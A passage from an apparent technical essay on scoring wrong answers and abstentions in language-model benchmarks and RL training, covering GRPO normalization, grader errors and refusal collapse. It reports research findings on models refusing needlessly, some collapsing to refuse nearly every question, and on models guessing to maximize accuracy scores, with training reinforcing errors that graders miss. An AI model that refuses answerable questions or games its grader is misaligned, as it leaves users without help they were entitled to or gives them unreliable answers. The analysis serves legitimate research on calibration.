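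This shows the incentive an accuracy ranking creates, but not how often developers follow it. Some have released models that a ranking by accuracy alone would penalize. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, even though its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly below o4-mini's. In Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience results of November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon seldom guessed when they didn't know the answer, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 guessed far more often and had the highest accuracy. These cases show that accuracy rankings don't decide everything, but they don't prove that OpenAI or Google gave up rank for the sake of honesty, because developers also choose models for other reasons, such as cost and performance on other tasks.

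Rankings may also be pushing developers in the other direction. In the same November 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon came first on net score, which penalizes errors. A company that wants to lead that list has a reason to train its models to abstain when unsure. To find out how strong either effect is, researchers would need to see the versions developers tested and rejected, along with their scores.

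## Penalty scaling: making a wrong answer cost what it should

A model's incentives match its user's if the error penalty, L, equals the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer saves a user $20 and a wrong one costs her $60. The harm is three times the benefit, so L should be 3, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 75%. If a wrong answer cost her $20, L would be 1 and the threshold would be 50%. If it cost her $180, L would be 9 and the threshold would be 90%.

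Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the confidence threshold for giving a diagnosis just above 99%. They intend the penalty to reflect both the work of checking answers and the harm errors cause.

These figures hold only if "I don't know" is worth nothing to the user. Its value depends on what she does next, and the right penalty changes with it, even when the harm from a wrong answer stays the same. If she has to spend $10 finding the answer elsewhere, abstaining is worth −$10 to her. The general formula for three scores then gives a threshold of (−10 + 60)/(20 + 60), or 62.5%, and a penalty of about 1.7. If she instead turns to an expert whose help is worth $15 after his fee, the threshold rises to about 94% and the penalty to 15.

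Wrong answers to the same question can also differ in how much harm they do. Overstating an elevator's weight limit is dangerous, while understating it is only inconvenient. A grader that has the true limit could deduct more for overstating it.

Mohamadi and colleagues concede that the harm from errors is hard to estimate, but even a rough estimate can help a lot. In the earlier example with a harm of 3 and evenly spread chances of being right, binary grading left the user 1.125 points per question worse off than the correct penalty would have. A penalty of 9, three times too large, would leave her only 0.045 points worse off, because most of the answers it suppresses have little expected value.

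### Errors the grader misses

A penalty deters guessing only if the grader notices the errors. Suppose the grader catches a wrong answer with probability d and otherwise marks it correct. A wrong answer then loses L points with probability d and earns 1 point with probability 1 − d, so the average score for answering is

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L).

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays when

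p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + L)).

If the grader catches half of all errors, a 3-point penalty sets the confidence threshold at 50% instead of 75%. If it catches only a quarter, the threshold falls to zero and the model does best by always guessing, as it would under binary grading. The table shows the penalty needed to keep the threshold at the developer's target.

| Errors the grader catches | L for a 50% threshold | L for a 75% threshold | L for a 90% threshold |
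|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 25% | 7 | 15 | 39 |

Economists worked out the same kind of adjustment for fines. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. If the police catch half as many offenders, doubling the fine leaves the average fine per offense unchanged. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied this reasoning to civil courts in *Punitive Damages* (1998), where they argued that when wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. A company held liable for only one in four accidents that each cause $1 million in harm should pay $4 million for that one.

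For a harm of 3 and a detection rate of one half, their rule gives a penalty of 6, but the table gives 7. The extra point is needed because the grader gives an undetected error the full point for a right answer. If it gave undetected errors 0, a penalty of 6 would be enough.

Becker also observed that enforcement costs money, so a society can save by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. A developer could similarly have experts check fewer answers and penalize the errors they find more heavily. If experts checked one answer in ten and the rest automatically earned a point, a penalty of 39 would keep the threshold at 75%. The average incentive would be the same as if experts checked every answer and the penalty were 3, but training would depend on a few very large deductions.

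This works when the developer picks which answers to check at random. It works less well when the grader has blind spots, because some kinds of error escape more often than others, and training reinforces the ones that escape. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 25% during training, the threshold set by a 7-point penalty would fall from 75% to 50%. No penalty is large enough to deter an error that the grader never catches. The developer would need a better grader, or at least regular expert checks on a sample of accepted answers to estimate how many errors were getting through.

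### Right answers marked wrong

Graders also reject some right answers, for instance when a model writes 1.5 and the answer key has 3/2. This makes answering riskier even for a model that knows the answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the total chance of being marked wrong, whether through the model's error or the grader's, is below 1/(1 + L).

Suppose the grader catches every error but also fails 5% of right answers. With a 3-point penalty, this raises the confidence needed to answer from 75% to about 79%, and with a 9-point penalty, from 90% to about 95%. With a 19-point penalty, even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it, because a 95% chance of winning 1 point only balances a 5% chance of losing 19. With the 100-point penalty that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for diagnosis, a model could gain by answering only if the grader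 failed fewer than one in 101 right answers.

Raising the penalty to make up for missed errors makes this problem worse. A grader that catches half of all errors needs a penalty of 7 points to set a 75% threshold. With that penalty, a model should stop answering entirely if the grader marks more than one in eight right answers wrong. With a 3-point penalty, the limit would be one in four. Polinsky and Shavell warned of a similar effect in law, where excessive damages can lead companies to take wasteful precautions or withdraw useful products.

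### Penalties in school exams

Educators call penalizing wrong exam answers "formula scoring." Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, just enough to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing. Students who could rule out some of the options still gained on average by guessing. For example, a student who could rule out three of the five options on each of 20 questions would gain a total of 7.5 points on average by guessing between the remaining two.

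In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel showed that under formula scoring, a student who wants the highest average score never does better by leaving a question blank. Instructions that discourage guessing can therefore hurt students who follow them. Students who misjudge their knowledge, or who care about something other than their average score, are harder to advise. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count only right answers, so that all students can follow the same simple advice to answer every question. The SAT adopted that method when it dropped its deduction for wrong answers in 2016.

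Later research found that scores on tests with penalties also reflect willingness to guess. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from an SAT history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but with a penalty, women skipped more questions than equally knowledgeable men, which lowered their scores. Attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap. Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski (2020) studied Chile's national college entrance exam before and after it dropped its penalty, and found that the change reduced the gender gap in skipped questions by 70%.

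Two models with equal knowledge might also get different scores on a benchmark that announces a penalty, because models differ in their aversion to risk. The twelve that Buchanan and Foster tested differed nearly fourfold. This is a good reason to report right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions separately.

That is a weaker reason to leave penalties out of training. An exam is meant to measure what a student knows, and a wrong guess on it harms nobody else. A model's wrong answer can harm a user who relies on it, so she benefits when the model withholds an answer it is unsure of. The penalty needed to protect her will usually be much larger than the quarter-point the SAT once deducted to offset the expected gain from random guessing.

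### Telling a model about the penalty

A developer can state a penalty for wrong answers in the question, use it to score answers during training, or both. Stating the penalty doesn't require changing the model's weights, but it helps only if the model acts on it.

In early tests, telling models about a penalty did little to make them abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option of saying "I don't know" for 0 points and told them that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On grade-school math, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On 1,273 questions from medical exams, no model ever abstained, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that gets 6% wrong and the rest right averages about −5 points per question, while one that always abstains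 scores 0.

GPT-4o was more cautious on harder questions. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, it abstained 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override behavior learned over thousands of training steps.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) suggests another explanation, based on experiments with three models from 2024. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have refused every question. They refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions in GPQA. The researchers then replaced these questions with a choice between four identical boxes, one of which held a prize. With the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

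The models' written reasoning suggests why. They calculated the average score from answering in only 4 of 100 sampled responses to science questions, compared with 95 of 100 sampled responses about the boxes. They could evidently do the arithmetic but seldom did it while also solving a problem. Sometimes this made them too cautious. In one response, a model gave its confidence as 95% but declined to answer because of an 8-point penalty, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average.

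Splitting the task into three prompts helped. The first got an answer, the second got the model's confidence in it, and the third had the model decide whether to submit it. With an 8-point penalty on GPQA, this raised the average score of six models from −3.47 to −1.31 per question, still below the 0 they would have scored by refusing every question.

Newer models respond more to a stated penalty. In their SimpleQA experiment with four leading models of late 2025, Kalai and colleagues reran every question with the scoring rule added, which they call an open rubric. They also repeated the consistency check, in which a model abstains if two of its answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question with a 1-point penalty.

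| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score, and the consistency check improved it further. Across thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But they still abstained too little because they overestimated their chances of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

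Kalai and colleagues also want to remove the conflict between accuracy and caution, since the check had lowered accuracy when the questions didn't mention scoring. With an open rubric and no penalty, all four models were slightly more accurate with the check (0.73 against 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro, for example). But because abstaining was pointless in this case, the researchers had changed the procedure so that a model chose the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The result shows that a developer can use a second answer to raise accuracy when wrong answers aren't penalized and to cut errors when they are, but it doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

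The rule's wording may also matter. In theory, a penalty for errors and a credit for abstaining can produce the same threshold, but Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that GPT-5 mini responded to them very differently. They asked the model factual questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects, and had it state its confidence with each answer. Whenever it abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had held back a right or wrong answer.

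When a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, GPT-5 mini held back 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 should have raised the confidence it needed to answer from 70% to above 99%, but it still held back only 47%. Raising the credit for abstaining to 40 increased the share to 78%. Abstaining then earned more than a right answer, yet the model still gave about two thirds of its right answers. It seems to have treated the numbers as a hint about how careful to be.

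Kalai and colleagues saw little difference between the two wordings in their own small test. This may be because their suggested instructions also state the threshold, for example by telling the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The model then doesn't have to work out the threshold from the points.

Zong and colleagues got better results by adding five principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then withheld 64% of its wrong answers and still gave 81% of its right ones. About 36% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 53% when the prompt contained only the question. But a well-calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 70% confident would have gotten less than 30% of its answers wrong.

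Announced penalties suit tests better than everyday use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A company could add a standing instruction for all users, but that would apply the same confidence threshold to every question, whether it was about an acronym or an elevator.

### Training with the penalty

Penalties have a stronger effect when they change the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A second version earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for either abstaining or answering wrongly. The models were tested on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell below gives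 the average share of right answers, then wrong ones. The models abstained on the rest.

| Model and test | Before training | Abstaining scores −1 | Abstaining scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
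| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

The models that lost a point for abstaining almost stopped abstaining. Those that scored 0 for it abstained on 37% to 69% of questions and made far fewer errors. Both schemes gave −1 for a wrong answer, so the difference in behavior came from the gap between the scores for errors and abstentions.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, using Llama with documents on CRAG. The formula for three scores gives thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% for abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how each version would score under two penalties.

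| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The abstention rate rose with the threshold, as it should. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral score of 0 is best and that rewarding abstention makes the model too cautious. But their measure subtracts one point per error, which favors the model trained with a 50% threshold. For a user who loses 3 points for each wrong answer, the more cautious version is the best of the three and the only one worth using.

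A developer might try to improve on this by rewarding abstention only on questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question before training, and gave a full point for abstaining on questions where every sample was wrong. This lowered the average net score from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the list of questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it learned.

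Mohamadi and colleagues tried a wider range of penalties in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each copy was trained with a different penalty for wrong answers, set at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 points. They prompted every copy to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident but never stated the penalty, so the copies could learn it only from their scores.

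The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copy trained with a 1-point penalty solved 77.5% of the puzzles, abstained on 19.5%, and either got the remaining 3% or so wrong or failed to answer in the required format. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The copy trained with a 10-point penalty was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. The copy trained with a 20-point penalty stopped answering altogether, although the 10-point copy would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the 20-point penalty.

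The model may have abstained on hard puzzles because of the limit on response length as well as uncertainty. At the start of training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles exceeded the limit. The grader deducted one and a half times the normal error penalty for a response that was cut off, even if its reasoning was sound. This gave the model an incentive to abstain on puzzles it could have solved with more space.

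Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reduced errors without using negative scores in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their method, Binary RAR, uses a second model to compare each response with web documents. The response earns 0 if the documents contradict any part of it and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. After this training, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, where the model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, where it abstained on 27.5%.

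With these scores, the threshold for answering is 100%. A right answer scores no higher than "I don't know", so a model trained only to maximize reward could abstain on everything. The method avoids this by also penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. Replacing doubtful answers with "I don't know" raises the reward a lot for a small change in behavior, while replacing reliable ones adds almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for changing behavior, the model began to give very short, uninformative responses. The strength of that penalty therefore determines how cautious the model becomes, even though it has no direct connection to the harm an error causes.

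Binary RAR is also an example of imperfect detection, because a false statement earns a full point if the documents don't mention the relevant fact. The researchers dropped training questions for which they had found fewer than three web pages, because too many errors would have gone undetected.

### The price of caution

The main objection to penalties is that they reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. Every trained model described above gave fewer right answers than it would have without a penalty or credit for abstaining. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the share of right answers was 5.7 to 10.3 percentage points lower than for the version that never gained by abstaining.

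Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often the missing answers would have been right. With documents, the Llama version that rarely abstained gave more right answers than the cautious version, by 7.8 percentage points, but also more wrong ones, by 28.9 points. If the two versions otherwise did equally well, the extra answers were right about 21% of the time. Across all four comparisons, this figure is between 12% and 22%. A user who wants only answers with a more than 50% chance of being right is better off without the extra ones.

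The result is closer on the logic puzzles. Based on the published scores, the copy trained with no penalty solved about 18 percentage points more of the puzzles than the copy trained with a 5-point penalty, and got about 15 percentage points more of them wrong, so its extra answers were right about 54% of the time. That is below the 83% threshold for a 5-point penalty, so withholding those answers was better on average. For homework help, where the threshold might be 50%, the user would be slightly better off with the copy trained with no penalty.

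These averages can hide needless refusals. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Meta's Llama 3 (8B) answered only 0.2% of the questions, although it could get about a third of them right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% under the same instruction. When an instruction doesn't state a confidence threshold, the threshold depends on the model.

Some training methods also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues tested one that replaces the answers to questions a model always gets wrong with "I don't know" and then trains the model to imitate the result. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, which weren't part of the training, a Llama model trained this way abstained 91% of the time and solved only 2%. A Llama model trained with a penalty for wrong answers solved 85%, slightly more than before training, and abstained on 3%. With the penalty method,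 a right answer scores higher than an abstention, so the model loses points if it abstains when it could have answered correctly. The imitation method has no such comparison between abstaining and answering.

A model can learn to abstain more without forgetting what it knew. When Chen and colleagues told their trained model to give its best guess on every question, its accuracy on PopQA was about the same as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%). On biographies, the number of claims it made fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

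A user can also recover some of the lost answers by asking again. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a 1-point penalty and asked it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. The share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its wrong or badly formatted responses rose from about 3% to 7%. About 79% of the additional answers were right, so many of the original refusals were needless for a user who needs to be only 50% sure. Because 79% is too low for a user who needs to be 90% sure, that user is better off accepting the first "I don't know".

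## How the training algorithm can undo a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers affects a model only through the training algorithm, and some algorithms change the scores before using them. GRPO, which Wei and colleagues used to train models with penalties, rescales the scores in every group of answers. In many groups, the rescaled scores are the same however large the penalty was.

### From score to advantage

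GRPO first subtracts the group's average from each answer's score, as in the earlier example of eight answers. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the answer's advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the more strongly training raises or lowers the chance of that answer.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right, and binary grading gives it 1 and the other seven 0. The average score is 1/8, so the right answer is 0.875 above average and the others are 0.125 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives the right answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If four of the eight were right, each right answer would get only +1, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

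Now suppose a group contains only two different scores, separated by a gap g, and a share k of the answers gets the higher one. Then

average = lower score + kg,

standard deviation = g√(k(1 − k)).

The higher-scoring answers are (1 − k)g above the average and the lower-scoring ones are kg below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

advantage of the higher-scoring answers = √((1 − k)/k),

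advantage of the lower-scoring answers = −√(k/(1 − k)).

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Suppose a group has five wrong answers and three abstentions. With a 1-point penalty, an abstention is 0.625 above the average, a wrong answer is 0.375 below it, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. With a 9-point penalty, all of these numbers are nine times as large. Each abstention therefore gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer gets −0.77 under both penalties. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantages, so all three penalties train the model in the same way for this group.

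GRPO rescales the scores in each group separately. Before rescaling, the gap between scores is 1 in a group of right answers and abstentions, and L in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. The confidence threshold depends on the ratio between these gaps, and this rescaling makes them equal. Multiplying every score in every group by the same number would leave the threshold unchanged.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on a model that seldom answers. If seven responses in a group abstain and one answers, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training therefore makes answering more common whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a 9-point penalty so that the model would answer only above 90%. The paper calls this an effective penalty of one. If the chosen penalty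 is larger than that, the division partly limits the model's losses again.

The penalty still has some effect in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.38 to 0.73 and lowers the right answer's from 1.89 to 0.95. Such groups may be why GRPO still produced more abstention when Wei and colleagues raised the score for abstaining.

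### One model for every threshold

The size of the penalty matters most when a single model has to follow whatever threshold its user states. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a model with GRPO. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct math problems, stated a random threshold in each prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it.

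Wu and colleagues then tested the model on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. It also refused too often at a threshold of zero, where refusing gains nothing, and often solved fewer problems than a model trained with binary rewards. Wu and colleagues attributed the results to noise from training on many thresholds at once, and switched to having the model state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues suggested another reason, that one model may lack the capacity to handle every attitude to risk.

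*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (Zefeng He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division. When the researchers repeated the training, most groups contained only one or two different scores. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. The most common groups came to be those in which every answer got the same score, and the model learns nothing from these.

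The paper's method, RLEC, still subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can make training unstable. The penalty for an error is 9 points at a 90% threshold and 1/9 of a point at a 10% threshold. An error at the higher threshold therefore counts 81 times as much, and a few of them can dominate an update.

To control this, RLEC multiplies all three scores by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number the developer chooses. Setting b to 0 leaves the scores unchanged. When b is 1, a right answer earns 1 − t, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t, which is never more than one point. The threshold is t in both cases. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model gets a strong signal about the threshold early and gentler updates later.

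The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them math problems and half from HotpotQA, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold had little effect on models trained with binary rewards, a fixed 1-point penalty or Wu and colleagues' method. When the researchers put the division back into RLEC, its abstention rates at different thresholds became almost the same again, which is good evidence that the division was the cause.

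Sampling more answers per question doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' method still failed with groups of 16 answers instead of 8, even on math problems, where the larger groups more often contained all three outcomes.

Some other researchers defend the division because it can make training faster and more stable. Here, with binary rewards, removing it lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 58.2%. RLEC's model scored 57.4% when told to answer every question.

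The model adjusted to the stated threshold, but its accuracy could still fall below it. At a threshold of 90%, it was right on only about 81% of the questions it answered. It did far worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer about 5% correctly. Averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 38 percentage points below the threshold. A larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points. The new algorithm lets the penalty affect training, but the model still needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

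### Forecasts pushed to the extremes

The same division distorts training when a model states probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded each model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so it should reward honest forecasts.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.25 more than the others. If it doesn't, they score 1.10 less. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15, so training on these scores favors the honest 70% forecast.

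GRPO's division removes that difference in size. The bolder forecasts get an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Because the event happens 70% of the time, their average advantage is +0.4, so training favors 90% over the true 70%. Once 90% is common, training favors 99% over 90% in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own fixed probability. A simple model trained with GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every kind of event that was more likely than not and 1% for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory results to estimate how likely it was that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell.

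| Task | Calibration error with the division | Calibration error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 |

Two other common algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, gave results close to those in the last column. A developer who checked only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50% would have missed the problem, because every algorithm was right about 75% of the time on the simulated events and 67% or 68% of the time on the gene experiments.

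### Refusing every question

A penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether, as happened to the copy that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a 20-point penalty. Che and colleagues prove that a simplified model will drift towards refusing everything when three conditions hold:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
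- The model decides whether to answer by using a signal of limited range that all questions share, so a push to refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action the model can take during training.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, earning 1 point for each right answer, losing 4.5 for each wrong one, and scoring 0 when it declines. Answering then raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 82%. The model has a 25% chance on each of 80 hard questions and a 95% chance on each of 20 easy ones. If it answers everything, it scores an average of −250 on the hard questions and 14.5 on the easy ones, for a total of −235.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions and score 14.5. Refusing everything scores 0, which achieves 94% of the possible improvement. If the model has only one setting for how willing it is to answer,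 lowering it improves the score so much that losing the points from the easy questions makes little difference.

A developer watching the average reward would see it rise steadily towards zero as the model stopped answering questions. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would instead come close to following Chow's rule.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior. This penalty pulls a model that has stopped answering back towards answering, but the pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal. If a is the chance that the model answers, a small change in its inclination to answer changes a in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Both the reward's push and the penalty's pull contain this factor. Once a model refuses 99.9% of the time, a small change in its inclination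 to answer hardly changes its behavior, so it hardly changes the penalty either.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a mixture much like the one in the example. They used an algorithm without GRPO's division, so the division can't have caused the result. On 500 easy questions that the model hadn't trained on, the median chance that it would answer fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time. This happened in all three runs.

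The researchers then repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions. The model kept answering the easy ones, so the signal from the hard questions had caused it to stop answering in the original runs. At the end of those runs, the measured strength of the reward signal was exactly zero, and the pull towards the original behavior was almost zero.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed just as fast but later recovered in part. Its median chance of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to almost 100% by about step 7,900, though the average chance was only 65%. Che and colleagues had predicted that a model could recover, but only after a long delay.

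GRPO's division changes the outcome for questions on which the model is moderately reliable. If the threshold is 82% and the model would get a question right 65% of the time, the penalty pushes it to answer less while most of the responses in a group are answers. Once answers become rare, the effective penalty drops to one and training pushes the model to answer more. Che and colleagues calculate that it should settle at roughly one answer per group. The developer's choice of group size would then determine how often the model abstains on such questions.

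These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers built the question mixture to satisfy their first condition, used one family of models, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Wei and colleagues' models learned to abstain without refusing every question. Che and colleagues suggest that those models' training questions may have been easy enough to avoid the collapse. That is uncertain, because the untrained models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the tests Wei and colleagues reported, so answering everything would have lost points there. Perhaps those models avoided the collapse because they could tell easy questions from hard ones well enough.

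To remedy this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and they withhold low-confidence answers only when people use the model. With the same mixture of questions, the share of easy questions that the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

### Setting the reward by what the group got right

Other researchers have kept abstention in training but changed its reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" in GRPO training with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group, so the model learned to abstain before it had learned to answer better. Accuracy dropped early in training with 64, 128 and 256 questions per update. With 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon abstained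 on every question, and training stopped because all its scores were the same.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in its group. If any response is right, right answers score 1, while wrong answers and abstentions score -1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers score -1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use binary grading, which doesn't favor abstaining. In the second, every question uses the new reward.

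The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with penalties of 1 and 3 points.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Binary grading | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
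| Scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL scored best with a 1-point penalty, but the simpler scheme scored higher with a 3-point penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the simpler scheme scored higher even with a 1-point penalty, 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models, using a measure that gives more weight to answering.

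The reward may explain why KARL answers more readily. If seven of the eight responses in a group are attempts to answer, each with the same chance p of being right, the eighth earns 1 for answering with probability p. It earns 1 for abstaining only if all seven others are wrong, with probability (1 − p)^7. The two probabilities are equal when p is about 20%, so answering scores better on average above that. If only one other response is an attempt, the threshold is 50%. The threshold therefore depends on how often the model already answers, but not on how much harm an error would do.

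*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining more gradually. It uses the right and wrong answers in the group to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. As this probability goes from 0 to 1, the score for abstaining rises from −0.5 to 0.5. With one right answer and five wrong ones, the probability is about 94% and an abstention earns 0.44. With five right and one wrong, an abstention loses 0.44. Right answers still earn at least 0.5, and wrong answers lose between 1 and 1.5 points, depending on the probability the model gave to its own words.

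Compared with scores of 1, 0 and −1, this raised the average share of answers that were right across three sets of questions from 64.6% to 68.7% for Llama and from 60.3% to 65.2% for Qwen. With a 1-point penalty for errors, Qwen's net score rose from 15.4 to 20.9, but Llama's stayed at about 21.8.

The adaptive score for abstaining accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 0 and kept the rest of the method, the share of answers that were right fell by 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. This may be partly because CalibraRL keeps GRPO's division. If a group has no right answers, or no wrong ones, changing the score for abstaining mostly changes the gap between that score and the score for answering, and the division cancels most of that change.

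### Details a rational agent would ignore

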